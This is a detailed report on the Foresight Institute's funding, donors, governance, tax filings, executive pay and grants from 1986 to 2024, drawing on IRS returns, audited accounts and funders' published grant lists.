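# The Foresight Institute: funding, donors and governance

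## What the institute is and who controls it

The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that makes grants, awards prizes and fellowships, and holds conferences on emerging technologies. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986, and James Bennett, an entrepreneur in commercial space launch, sat on its first board. It originally focused on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of molecular machines to build products with atomic precision. According to *1989*, the institute's history of its first conference, Drexler thought people would learn to observe and build at the scale of molecules, and that molecular machines could then build more machines like themselves, which would speed up economic growth. Speakers at that conference also discussed whether society would use the technology wisely, whether research on it should stay open, and whether it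 could greatly extend human life.

Nanotechnology is now one of several fields the Foresight Institute works in. *Allison Duettmann*, the institute's biography of its former chief executive, lists programmes in AI, longevity biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology, space and neurotechnology. *Fund the science and technology of the future*, an appeal to donors by the institute, describes the common thread as work that established institutions find too early, too ambitious or too far between disciplines. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, a compilation of its tax filings, shows spending rising from $209,328 in 2013 to $3,749,519 in 2024. Over the same period, the institute went from no employees to six.

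### Charitable status and the public support test

The Foresight Institute is a 501(c)(3) public charity, a type of US nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It pays no income tax on money it raises for its charitable purposes, and American donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It would owe tax on profit from a business unrelated to those purposes, but it reported no such business in its audited accounts for 2024. In exchange, it may not enrich its insiders or take part in election campaigns, and it may do only a limited amount of lobbying on legislation. It may do other work on public policy. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 records $44,036 of spending on policy research and education, including briefings for policymakers, and no lobbying. That return, also called Form 990, is the yearly report of income, spending, officers and governance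 that a US nonprofit files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

The date of the institute's tax exemption is uncertain. Holdings' *The Foresight Institute*, a directory entry, dates the IRS ruling to May 1991, but it also dates the institute's founding to 1991, which is five years too late. Neither the 2013 return nor the 2024 accounts date the ruling. Around 1991, the IRS commonly gave new charities a provisional ruling on their public-charity status for their first years and a final one later. May 1991 may therefore be the date of a final ruling, in which case donors could have deducted their gifts well before then.

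A 501(c)(3) organisation is classed as a private foundation unless it shows that it qualifies as a public charity. The institute qualifies through the public support test, which usually requires at least one third of a charity's income over five years to come from a broad range of sources. Private foundations, which are usually funded by one family or company, pay tax on their investment income, must generally distribute a minimum amount each year and face stricter rules on dealings with insiders.

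The 2013 calculation covers the five years from 2009 to 2013. Total support was $1,371,897, made up of $1,304,614 in gifts, $62,708 in investment income and $4,575 in other income. This excludes $91,454 in conference fees and similar receipts. Each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the total, or $27,438. If someone gave $100,000 over the five years, the full amount would count in the total, but only $27,438 would count as public support. Donors gave $261,590 above their caps. Subtracting that from the gifts leaves $1,043,024 in public support, or 76% of total support.

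Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a website's presentation of the 2024 return, has the figures for the same calculation eleven years later.

| | Five years to 2013 | Five years to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and grants received | $1,304,614 | $15,195,878 |
| Total support | $1,371,897 | $16,337,148 |
| Cap for each private donor (2%) | $27,438 | $326,743 |
| Gifts above the cap | $261,590 | $6,557,748 |
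| Public support | $1,043,024 | $8,638,130 |
| Public support as a share of the total | 76.03% | 52.87% |

The institute still passed the public support test comfortably in 2024, with about $3.2 million more public support than it needed. Its public support share had been 75.7% a year earlier, so the fall was sudden and came with the large gifts of 2024. Money above the cap rose from 20% of all gifts in the earlier period to 43% in the later one.

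The percentage is an imperfect measure of how many people support a charity, because the cap does not apply to gifts from governments or from other publicly supported charities. A wealthy person can give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. That charity then appears as the giver, and the gift has generally counted in full as public support.

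Donations rose by $585,234 in 2013. If one private donor had given all the money above the cap, that person's gifts over five years would have totalled $289,028 (the excess plus the cap), so one donor subject to the cap cannot explain the rise. Either several people gave, or some of the money came through a body not subject to the cap.

### The board

The institute's voting directors legally control it. In 2013 there were three, two of whom counted as independent under the IRS definition, which mainly excludes people whom the organisation pays or does business with. That year's tax return lists six people but does not show which of them had votes. Bennett and the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton had the title of director. The third voting director was probably Peterson, whose $10,000 in pay would explain why only two counted as independent. In 2024 there were again three voting directors,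 all independent.

The directors fill vacancies on the board themselves. In its 2013 return, the institute reported that it had no members or stockholders in the legal sense, that only the directors could elect or appoint directors, and that no board decision needed anyone else's approval. Neither donors nor the dues-paying supporters whom the institute called members had a vote. The answers for 2024 were the same, although Siviq lists one of them as a "no" to "Key decisions subject to board approval". That label reverses the meaning, because the IRS question is whether decisions need approval from people other than the directors.

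Donors can still bind the board through restricted gifts, which the institute may spend only on the purpose or in the period the donor sets. At the end of 2024, $4,214,866 of the institute's $8,882,581 in net assets was restricted in this way. The institute's general rule is to sell most donated cryptocurrency as soon as it reasonably can, and the directors must approve holding any for longer. This is the one specific financial power of the board that the accounts mention.

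In mid-2026, Foresight Institute's *About* page listed six people under the heading "Oversight": Peterson, Bennett, Dean Tribble, Sonia Arrison, Brandon Goldman and Carrie Radomski. Only three of the six, Tribble, Arrison and Bennett, had the title of director in the 2024 return, which matches its count of three voting members. Goldman was treasurer and Radomski secretary. Peterson last appeared among the officers and directors in the 2018 return. Bennett, a member of the founding board, has the longest record and appears in every return from 2013 to 2024.

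Most of the six hold positions in the institute's fields. Foresight Institute's *Directors and Advisors* describes Tribble, who is now affiliated with the blockchain company Agoric, as a designer of early smart-contract systems. *Directors and Advisors* also lists Arrison, who founded 100 Plus Capital and wrote a book on radical life extension, as a board member of the Thiel Foundation, the investor Peter Thiel's philanthropy. Bennett advises the National Space Society. Goldman is a partner at the venture firm Lionheart Ventures and, according to Foresight Institute's *Brandon Goldman*, focuses on AI safety as an investor and adviser. The Org's *Carrie Radomski* lists directorships at two longevity societies and at Biostasis Technologies, which researches human cryopreservation. Peterson has served on the advisory board of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies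 the risks of advanced AI, according to the biographical page *Christine L. Peterson*.

Some of these outside roles also overlap. An earlier version of Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann* lists Lionheart among the companies the chief executive advised, so she and the treasurer both had ties to the venture firm. In its 2024 return, the institute reported no business relationships among its officers and directors, and no grants to them or their families. Those answers are compatible with the Lionheart connection, because the IRS definition of a business relationship covers employment, sizeable transactions and shared roles as owners, directors or officers, and an advisory post can easily fall outside it.

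### Policies and audits

In 2013 the institute had no written policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, or keeping and destroying documents. The tax code did not require them, as the IRS notes on the form. A conflict-of-interest policy is the usual safeguard where directors and grantees move in the same circles, but an organisation with no employees, which gave $21,001 in prizes that year, had less need of such policies than a larger grantmaker. An accounting firm prepared the institute's tax return, but no independent accountant audited or reviewed its financial statements.

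By 2024 the institute reported that it had policies on conflicts of interest and document retention, and that its officers and directors disclosed their interests each year. Under the conflict policy, a person with a financial interest in a proposed transaction must disclose that interest to the directors or committee members considering the transaction. Siviq does not reproduce the institute's answer on whistleblowers.

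The institute's accounts were also audited, and it has published both the accounts and the auditor's report. Siviq's checklist marks audited financial statements "no", but the underlying data on the same page has a "yes". Charity Navigator's *The Foresight Institute*, a rating that draws on the 2024 return, also credits the institute with financial statements and a committee to oversee the audit. The audited accounts and the tax return differ by $5,000 in revenue, which the institute attributes to a grant it identified late.

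The institute's growth probably explains the change. California, where the institute is incorporated, requires charities with gross revenue of $2 million or more a year, excluding certain government grants, to have an independent audit and an audit committee. The institute's revenue was below $2 million in every year from 2010 to 2021 and reached $2,404,522 in 2022. A separate federal audit rule for organisations that spend large amounts of federal grant money did not apply to the institute in 2024.

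On both its 2013 and 2024 returns, the institute answered no when asked whether it set its top official's pay through a process that included approval by independent people, comparison with pay elsewhere, and a written record made at the time. It therefore did not report following the procedure that gives a charity its best defence if the IRS challenges a salary as excessive. The board may still have approved the salary, since California law separately requires a charity's board or a board committee to do so. The form may also have been filled in carelessly. The 2024 return describes the review of the return by the "President, Past President and Treasurer" in the same words as the 2013 return, even though the institute's top official was by then called the chief executive.

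### Presidents and pay

Drexler was chairman at the time of the 1989 conference. Peterson later served as president and by 2013 was past president, working 20 hours a week for $10,000. Paul Melnyk, the president that year, worked an hour a week without pay. The post became paid in 2014, and Melnyk earned $70,000 in 2015.

Julia Bossmann, whom the institute introduced as a former McKinsey consultant with a degree in psychology and neuroscience, became president in 2016. Peterson praised Bossmann's vision for both AI and atomically precise construction. The 2018 return still lists Bossmann as president, by then without pay. Allison Duettmann joined in 2015 and is listed as research director in 2019 and president in 2020. The 2020 return also lists Steve Burgess, the long-serving treasurer, as president, and he may have held the title for part of the year. Duettmann led the institute until October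 2026, then joined its board. Her biography does not name a successor.

ProPublica lists her pay for each year from 2020, excluding benefits of up to $8,696 a year.

| Year | Duettmann's pay | Institute's spending | Pay as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $90,750 | $402,505 | 22.5% |
| 2021 | $119,500 | $1,048,841 | 11.4% |
| 2022 | $165,461 | $1,966,829 | 8.4% |
| 2023 | $216,000 | $2,623,084 | 8.2% |
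| 2024 | $276,150 | $3,749,519 | 7.4% |

Her pay tripled while spending rose ninefold, so her pay fell as a share of spending. The falling share makes the increase look smaller than it was, because the institute passed much of the later spending on to others. Excluding the $1,468,345 in grants and prizes, her salary was 12% of spending in 2024, about the same as in 2023.

Siviq places the 2024 salary, with benefits, above that of 75% of comparable nonprofits, meaning those in a band from $10 million to $25 million. The institute's revenue was $9.4 million. It seems to fall in that band only on its gross receipts of $13.8 million, which include the full proceeds of selling donated cryptocurrency and securities. The salary might well rank higher among organisations closer to the institute's actual size.

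### What the filings disclose

Federal law requires a charity to show its exemption application and recent annual returns to anyone who asks. The full return, Form 990, lists income by broad type, assets, spending, and the names and pay of officers and directors. It also names US organisations that received more than $5,000 in grants. Smaller nonprofits may file a shorter version that omits most of the governance questions, as the institute did for 2010 to 2012. Charity Navigator marks the institute down because its 2024 return did not report that the form was available on its website. The institute has since posted the return there, next to the audit.

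A public charity reports its largest contributors to the IRS on an attachment called Schedule B, but the law lets it remove their names and addresses from the public copy to protect their privacy. In the public data for 2024, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces the contributor's name, address and amount.

Some gifts can be found in the funders' public disclosures. Private foundations must list their grants in their tax returns, and some other funders publish theirs by choice. A grant from a donor-advised fund may appear in the return of the charity that holds the account, usually without the name of the person who recommended it. An individual who gives directly need not appear in any public document.

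## Members, individual donors and conferences, 1986 to 2020

Until about 2020, the Foresight Institute relied mostly on donations from individuals. Some gave small sums each year and received a newsletter, others pledged larger amounts over several years, and a few funded prizes. Conference fees and corporate sponsors supplied the rest. Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, founded in 1975 to promote space settlement, in which Drexler had been active. They wanted a smaller organisation that would concentrate on nanotechnology. The institute kept its ties to space enthusiasts and co-sponsored the 1991 conference of the National Space Society, into which L5 had merged.

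### Newsletters and membership

In 1990 the minimum donation was $25 a year, according to the Foresight Institute's newsletter, *Foresight Update No 10* (1990). Anyone who gave that much received the newsletter and two series of papers, called Backgrounds and Briefings, though the institute did not sell subscriptions as such. Supporters could also give a year's publications as a holiday present. Issue No 10 also went out free on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups.

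The institute's wish list in that issue included Macintosh computers, a second laser printer, a second fax machine, a small photocopier and office space near Palo Alto. The institute also sought volunteers with experience in fundraising and grant writing. So many high school debaters wrote in for material on nanotechnology that the institute asked them for $4 each.

Some supporters donated time. Apple Computer paid for Ted Kaehler, one of its computer scientists, to spend a sabbatical in 1990 working with Drexler on a catalogue of molecular brackets, small structures for holding parts of a molecular machine in place. Volunteers sent in press cuttings and technical articles. One of them, Steven Vetter, was the institute's secretary by 2013.

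### Senior Associates

The institute asked its more committed supporters to become Senior Associates by pledging at least $250 a year for five years, or $1,250 in total (Peterson, 1997, *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering*). The annual minimum was ten times the basic donation of 1990. The pledges also gave the institute some idea of its future income. The scheme covered two sister organisations as well, so some of the money may have gone to them.

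The main benefit was an invitation to private weekend meetings, closed to the press. In 1997 the speakers included Drexler, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and James Von Ehr, who had founded the nanotechnology company Zyvex. The talks also covered life extension, space and "technolibertarianism". Peterson told people to bring a CV if they wanted a new job.

Attending cost an extra $95 in 1997, which covered food and other direct costs. In 1999 the fee was $215, or $265 for late registration, according to the Foresight Institute (1999). The 1999 fee included all meals from Friday evening to Sunday lunch, while in 1997 people had bought their own dinners, so the increase did not necessarily produce a surplus. Senior Associates also had access to a password-protected section of the institute's website.

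Senior Associates had no vote, but they had some influence. The institute moved their 1997 meeting to the spring because they had asked it to keep the event separate from its autumn research conference. After a gathering in 2000, four participants wrote to the leadership to propose small working groups that would develop the ideas from these weekends. Another Senior Associate, Pat Gratton, thought the membership was split between idealists and people with a commercial outlook. Gratton found almost nobody with a "guardian" mentality, the writer Jane Jacobs's term for that of people who protect and regulate a society, and worried that the group would overlook guardians' concerns.

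By then the list of past speakers and participants included Eric Schmidt, Esther Dyson, Bill Joy and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson. The list does not distinguish Senior Associates from invited speakers, so it is not evidence that these people gave money. The institute later renamed the Senior Associates scheme Participating Members. Foresight Institute's *vision weekend*, a page about its annual meeting, describes these members as mostly people with a technical background, along with architects, lawyers, ministers, pilots and full-time parents.

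### The 2000 challenge grant

In 2000, the institute had a $35,000 challenge grant, meaning that a donor had promised to match other people's gifts up to that amount. If supporters gave the full $35,000 by the end of the year, the campaign would bring in $70,000. On 30 December, the Foresight Institute (2000) reminded supporters that they had one day left to have their gifts doubled and to deduct them from that year's taxable income.

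The suggested amounts ranged from $45 to $5,000 and above. The institute also recommended giving shares, because a donor who gives shares that have risen in value can generally deduct their full market value and avoid tax on the gain. The notice did not name the matching donor. A successful match does not prove that the offer raised extra money, since some supporters would have given anyway and the matching donor might have too.

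### Kapor and the sister organisations

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, gave money that helped the institute create two sister organisations in 1991. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM) took on research, and the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology (CCIT) took on legal and policy questions. The Foresight Institute kept education, conferences and publications.

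IMM carried out and funded research. It described much of this research as too pioneering for the usual funders, in a text reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM)*. Drexler became a research fellow there while remaining chairman of the Foresight Institute. Neil Jacobstein has chaired IMM since 1992, according to a biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. By 1993 Bennett, the Foresight Institute's longest-serving director, was president of CCIT.

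The three organisations were close in practice. They had some of the same leaders and shared the Senior Associates scheme, and in 1997 the same project manager worked for both the Foresight Institute and IMM. Kapor's money did not give IMM a lasting income. In 2013 IMM had revenue of $2,194 and assets of $14,028.

### Conferences and prizes

The first conference, in October 1989, drew about 150 people, according to MIT Technology Review. A public conference in November 1992 had more than 200 participants, including investors, policymakers and students. Registration fees did not cover its costs, and the Foresight Institute credited corporate sponsors with making it possible in its February 1993 newsletter. Apple was the main sponsor. The others were Beckman Instruments, Global Business Network, BIOSYM Technologies, nanothinc and the public relations firm Niehaus Ryan Haller. All but nanothinc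 had helped with earlier meetings. By its ninth research conference, in 2001, the Foresight Institute was offering gold, silver and bronze sponsorships.

During a brainstorming session at the 1992 conference, someone proposed a prize for molecular nanotechnology, and Kaehler and another member, Marc Arnold, pledged the first money. In October 1993 the institute awarded the first Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology, worth $5,000, to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology who had modelled a molecular tool for removing hydrogen atoms. The Foresight Institute (1993) then invited donations for the next prize.

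In November 1995 the institute announced a much larger prize, the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, for the first person or group to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device that met set specifications. Von Ehr and Arnold, a venture capitalist from St Louis, contributed most of the funding, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Ralph Merkle was well placed to know, as he advised IMM and spoke regularly at the institute's meetings. No one had claimed the prize by 2013. Such a prize can attract attention for years before the institute has to pay it.

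### Income from 2010 to 2020

ProPublica has compiled figures for the institute's income for each year from 2010. In the table, fees are mainly receipts from conferences and other events. Total income also includes investment income and gains on assets the institute sold.

| Year | Donations | Fees | Total income | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $110,761 | $16,825 | $136,880 | $5,647 | $322,001 |
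| 2011 | $90,622 | $49,819 | $155,235 | $74 | $300,237 |
| 2012 | $175,803 | $745 | $182,511 | $31,731 | $342,830 |
| 2013 | $761,037 | $24,065 | $814,135 | $604,807 | $933,569 |
| 2014 | $188,112 | $17,235 | $223,038 | −$85,191 | $837,061 |
| 2015 | $164,399 | $1,550 | $173,114 | −$82,787 | $739,291 |
| 2016 | $261,643 | $3,508 | $278,578 | −$124,511 | $655,735 |
| 2017 | $374,243 | $20,254 | $454,996 | $1,889 | $713,081 |
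| 2018 | $361,712 | $16,859 | $430,270 | −$48,789 | $565,755 |
| 2019 | $428,316 | $55,355 | $512,846 | $34,631 | $734,239 |
| 2020 | $476,080 | $10,080 | $501,957 | $99,452 | $980,050 |

Donations made up 88% of the institute's income over the eleven years, and fees less than 6%. Its total income for the period was about $3.9 million, less than half of what it received in 2024.

The filings do not show how much money came from ordinary members. Form 990 has a line for membership dues, but the institute left it blank in 2013 and reported all its donations under a general heading. It spent only $1,631 on fundraising that year.

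### The rise in donations in 2013

Donations rose by $585,234 in 2013 and fell back almost to their old level the next year. The Foresight Institute's 2013 return lists no government grants. It reports no more than $25,000 in non-cash gifts, so donated shares or cryptocurrency cannot explain the rise. Most of the money was still in savings at the end of the year. Unrestricted net assets grew by $576,277 and restricted assets by $14,462, so the directors could spend nearly all of the money as they chose.

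The $585,234 increase could not have come from a single private donor subject to the public support test's 2% cap of $27,438. That donor's gifts would have exceeded the cap by $557,796, more than twice the excess the institute reported for all donors together. If private donors supplied the whole increase, they could have given at most $261,590 in total above their caps, plus up to $27,438 each within them. That would take at least twelve donors, and the IRS generally counts close relatives as one donor.

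Much of the money more likely came through another public charity, perhaps from a donor-advised fund, than from twelve people responding to a special appeal. It would be odd for so many large donors to appear in one year and then nearly all stop. The cap does not apply to grants from public charities, so one wealthy person could have supplied most of the money. This is an inference from the totals, as the public return names no donor.

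The institute ran deficits totaling $292,489 from 2014 to 2016, which used up 48% of the 2013 surplus. The main new cost was pay. The officers and directors listed in the returns earned a total of $10,000 in 2013 and $300,292 over the following three years, slightly more than the combined deficits. In effect, the 2013 donations allowed the institute to pay its leaders before it had the regular income to do so.

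Donations then grew, and from 2017 to 2020 the institute took in slightly more than it spent. Its net assets rose by more than the surpluses of 2019 and 2020, probably because its investments gained value. Money was still tight, and in *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope*, an appeal to donors for 2019, the institute said it was losing money on its salons, small discussion evenings that guests paid for by donation. It asked for $20,000 to hold ten salons, and for support for an annual meeting on coordination between AI organisations.

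### Open Philanthropy's 2015 study

One grant from a large foundation could have changed the institute's finances, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy, a major grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, looked at the institute's original field. Its brief investigation, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, was meant to help the grantmaker decide what to study further. Nick Beckstead, who had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford, prepared it. The research consisted mainly of conversations with five people, including Drexler and two physicists who doubted parts of Drexler's programme.

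Open Philanthropy found only a few small nonprofits working explicitly on the technology. It named the Foresight Institute, IMM and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and acknowledged that it knew little about their activities. It reported the Foresight Institute's 2013 revenue as $814,135, but the institute's income fell to $223,038 in 2014.

Open Philanthropy had two reasons to hesitate over funding atomically precise manufacturing, even though a shortage of money in a field is usually an argument for a philanthropist to enter it. Scientists disagreed about whether the technology was feasible, and a review by the US National Academy of Sciences had been inconclusive. If it did work, it could make computers, materials and medicine far cheaper and better, but it could also let governments or small groups produce new weapons quickly and cheaply. Open Philanthropy was therefore highly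 uncertain whether faster progress would be good. This doubt applied directly to the Foresight Institute, which gave prizes to speed up the research.

The study listed several options for a funder, including helping scientists agree on whether the technology was feasible, supporting policy research, paying for technical work or simply monitoring progress. According to the study, policy research might have little effect until there was more agreement that the technology was possible. Richard Jones, one of the physicists interviewed, estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is $15 million a year, more than eighty times the institute's 2015 income.

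In the study, Open Philanthropy announced no grant to the institute. It could have made a small grant later, but not a large one before 2021, because the institute's public returns show total donations below $480,000 in every year from 2014 to 2020.

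## Large gifts and philanthropic grants since 2021

Donations to the Foresight Institute more than tripled in 2021, to $1.56 million, and reached $8.01 million in 2024. ProPublica lists figures from each year's tax return.

| Year | Donations | Events and other fees | Gains on asset sales | Investment and other income | Total revenue | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,558,371 | $0 | $33,095 | $8,420 | $1,599,886 | $551,045 |
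| 2022 | $2,382,693 | $872 | $4,393 | $16,564 | $2,404,522 | $437,693 |
| 2023 | $2,917,305 | $333,833 | $228,123 | $77,752 | $3,557,013 | $933,929 |
| 2024 | $8,006,985 | $575,642 | $743,801 | $30,206 | $9,356,634 | $5,607,115 |

Donations made up 88% of revenue over these four years, the same share as from 2010 to 2020, but the gifts were much larger.

The column for asset sales shows gains, not the full sale price. If someone gave the institute Bitcoin worth $100,000 and it later sold the coins for $120,000, it would report a $100,000 donation and a $20,000 gain.

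ProPublica's figures stop at 2024. The 2025 return was due no later than mid-November 2026, and returns often take months to reach public databases. Several funders have announced grants for 2025 and 2026, but we have no totals for those years to compare them with.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Some of the new money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates grant applications for donors concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and advice while the donors decide where their money goes. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

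Organisations apply to a funding round, and a changing group of assessors, called recommenders, studies the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. For example, a recommender might value an applicant's first $50,000 highly because it would pay for a planned project, and value the next $50,000 much less. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them as the round goes on.

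The donors, whom SFF calls funders, similarly estimate how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct more of the money. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the budget among the recommenders and calculates what the applicants would receive. SFF calls this the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Funders can also adjust the results before settling on final amounts, according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of one round, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*.

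The funder then pays the charity, often through a donor-advised fund. When SFF pays through its fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the foundation counts as the donor.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published grant table lists four rounds in which funders supported the Foresight Institute itself. These grants were all for general support, so the institute could choose how to spend the money.

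| SFF round | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $80,000 |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $51,000 |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $175,000 |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $769,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $293,000 |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $51,000 |

These grants total $1,126,000 without the matching pledge, and 73% of that comes from the 2026 round. SFF had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round that year, but the final figure was $63.64 million.

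The institute receives the matching money only if it raises money elsewhere. SFF's definition, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, gives 2-to-1 as an example of a matching rate. If Tallinn paid two dollars for every outside dollar, the institute would have to raise $146,500 to collect the full pledge. At 1-to-1, it would have to raise $293,000.

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which studied atomically precise manufacturing in 2015 and announced no grant to the institute. He has since supported the institute outside Open Philanthropy, through the small 2026 grant.

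A fifth entry in SFF's table records a gift that the Foresight Institute received on behalf of the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research lab. Tallinn gave the $485,000 in the second half of 2021. New projects often use an established charity in this way until they can take tax-deductible gifts themselves. By early 2023 the lab was using a different charity, and by 2024 it received SFF money directly.

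The Foresight Institute's donation figures may include this $485,000, although it did not support the institute's own work. Under US accounting rules, a charity generally records such money as income if it controls how the money is used rather than just passing it on. If the institute recorded the whole grant in 2021, the grant accounts for 45% of that year's rise in donations.

SFF's 2026 list also includes a $523,000 grant to the Transformative Futures Foresight Institute, the receiving charity for a project called Technology Strategy Roleplay. This is a separate organization, so the grant is not part of the Foresight Institute's total.

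### Grants from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on risks from advanced technology, has given the Foresight Institute larger sums. Most of this money was for Existential Hope, a programme of podcasts, prizes and world-building about good long-term futures.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) largest grant to the Foresight Institute was $1 million for Existential Hope, according to FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2023). FLI published that page in July 2023, but its *2022 Grants* lists the grant, so it belongs to 2022.

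The next grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was $290,000 for Existential Hope and "tech trees", which map the steps that might lead to a future technology. The amount comes from a second FLI page with the same title, *Foresight Institute* (2023), published in October. This grant is the only one to the Foresight Institute in FLI's *2023 Grants*. In July 2026, FLI announced another $485,000 to expand Existential Hope and involve people from more parts of the world, according to its *Foresight Institute* (2026).

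FLI also gave $247,000 for a course and a set of tools on world-building, the detailed imagining of possible futures. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile compiled from FLI's tax filings, dates the grant to 2025. The profile's dates are unreliable, since it lists annual giving of $207.1 million beside total expenses of $17.4 million, and those figures cannot describe the same year. FLI's lists for 2022 and 2023 do not include the grant, so 2024 or 2025 is more likely.

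The four grants total $2,022,000, which is more than Tallinn has given through SFF for the institute's own work, even with the full matching pledge. Tallinn co-founded FLI, so the two sources are not entirely separate. FLI has also made grants in SFF rounds, but SFF's table lists none from FLI to the Foresight Institute, so these figures do not count the same money twice.

If the institute collects the whole matching pledge, the grants that Tallinn, Moskovitz and FLI announced in 2026 will total $1,598,000, slightly more than all the donations it received in 2021.

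### Donations without a named donor

The grants from SFF's funders and FLI account for a good part of the institute's income in 2022 but very little of it in 2024. The table below shows each grant under the year given in the funder's list. It leaves out the AI Objectives Institute money and the world-building grant because it is unclear how or when the Foresight Institute recorded them.

| Year | All donations | Grants with a named donor | Share |
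|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,558,371 | $0 | 0% |
| 2022 | $2,382,693 | $1,080,000 | 45% |
| 2023 | $2,917,305 | $290,000 | 10% |
| 2024 | $8,006,985 | $51,000 | 0.6% |
| Total | $14,865,354 | $1,421,000 | 10% |

The yearly shares are approximate. A funder may choose a grant in December and pay it the next spring, or pay a large grant in instalments. SFF also makes "speculation grants", which give some applicants money before a funding round has finished and are covered retroactively by a later round. The institute can record a firm promise as income before the money arrives. FLI's pages and SFF's table both list "recommended" amounts, which don't prove that a payment was made on a particular date. These differences affect the four-year total less.

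About $13.4 million of the donations from 2021 to 2024 has no publicly named donor. Counting the $485,000 for the AI Objectives Institute and the $247,000 for world-building as attributed reduces this to $12.7 million, or 86% of all donations. For 2024 alone, at least $7.7 million of the $8.0 million has no publicly named donor. The institute's public tax returns omit contributors' names.

The public support test shows that some of the unnamed donors gave a lot. In the five years to 2024, private donors gave a combined $6,557,748 above the individual cap of $326,743. Even if the cap applied to every known grant from FLI and Tallinn in that period, including the two uncertain ones, those grants would account for only about $1.5 million of the excess. The remaining $5 million or so must have come from other private donors who each gave more than the cap.

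The Foresight Institute quotes praise from Juan Benet of the technology company Protocol Labs on its donation page but does not identify him as a donor. In late 2024 the institute had a $45,000 matching grant for its year-end appeal. The institute's *Your year end gift gets doubled* does not identify the funder. The grant was $10,000 larger than the challenge grant of 2000 and far too small to change the institute's 2024 total much.

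### Cryptocurrency gifts

Donations jumped in 2024 mainly because of cryptocurrency. Donors gave coins worth $4,508,540, or 56% of all donations that year, according to the audited accounts in the Foresight Institute's *Statement of Financial Position*. Other donations were about $3.5 million, compared with $2.9 million from all sources in 2023.

Donors restricted $4,491,357 of these coins to AI safety and an endowment, and left $17,183 unrestricted. The accounts do not name the donors or give their number. The restricted coins could equally have come from one private donor or several. If one person gave them all, the amount above that donor's cap would have been about $4.2 million, well within the total excess in the public support test.

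In an earlier version of its donation page, the Foresight Institute invited people who wanted to give cryptocurrency anonymously to contact it through Protonmail, an encrypted email service. It also offered to hold or sell the coins, as the donor preferred. Under the institute's rule on selling donated coins, a request to hold them would presumably have to go to the board.

Foresight's current donation page lists addresses for Bitcoin, Ethereum, the dollar-linked USD Coin and Solana. Anyone can look up transfers to these addresses on public blockchains, but a sender's address does not by itself identify the donor, and a large donor could arrange to send funds to an unlisted address.

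The institute values donated cryptocurrency at its average price on Coinbase, Kraken and Binance at the time of the donation. It reports any later profit from selling the coins in the column for asset sales. Of the $743,801 in that column for 2024, $618,967 seems to have come from cryptocurrency and the rest from other investments. The accounts label these two amounts as sale proceeds, but they are probably gains, because they add up exactly to the reported gain and the institute's gross receipts of $13.8 million imply that it sold about $5.2 million of assets.

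### The balance sheet at the end of 2024

A balance sheet shows what an organisation owns and owes on one day. On 31 December 2024 the institute had the following.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash | $1,140,300 |
| Money owed to the institute | $1,053,449 |
| Prepaid expenses | $68,576 |
| Investments | $3,617,093 |
| Intangible assets (cryptocurrency) | $3,035,112 |
| **Total assets** | **$8,914,530** |
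| Debts | $31,949 |
| **Net assets** | **$8,882,581** |

The investments were mostly exchange-traded funds, with some individual shares, mutual funds and cash. The "intangible assets" were cryptocurrency, 81% of it Bitcoin and most of the rest Ether.

The institute recorded the coins at cost, which for a gift means their value on the day it arrived, so the $3.04 million is not their market value at the end of 2024. From 2025, US accounting rules require organisations to show most cryptocurrency at its current market price. This change alone could alter the net assets in the institute's next accounts.

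Donors had restricted $4,214,866 of the net assets to four purposes:

- $2,027,648 for an endowment for whole brain emulation, the proposed reproduction of a brain's workings on a computer
- $1,424,369 for AI safety
- $421,984 for the Feynman Prizes in nanotechnology
- $340,865 for fellowships

A charity normally invests an endowment permanently and spends only the returns. But the Foresight Institute's accounts class its brain emulation endowment as money to spend on a specified purpose, so the institute may be able to spend the principal. According to one of its appeals, the institute was still raising money for this endowment before its fortieth anniversary year.

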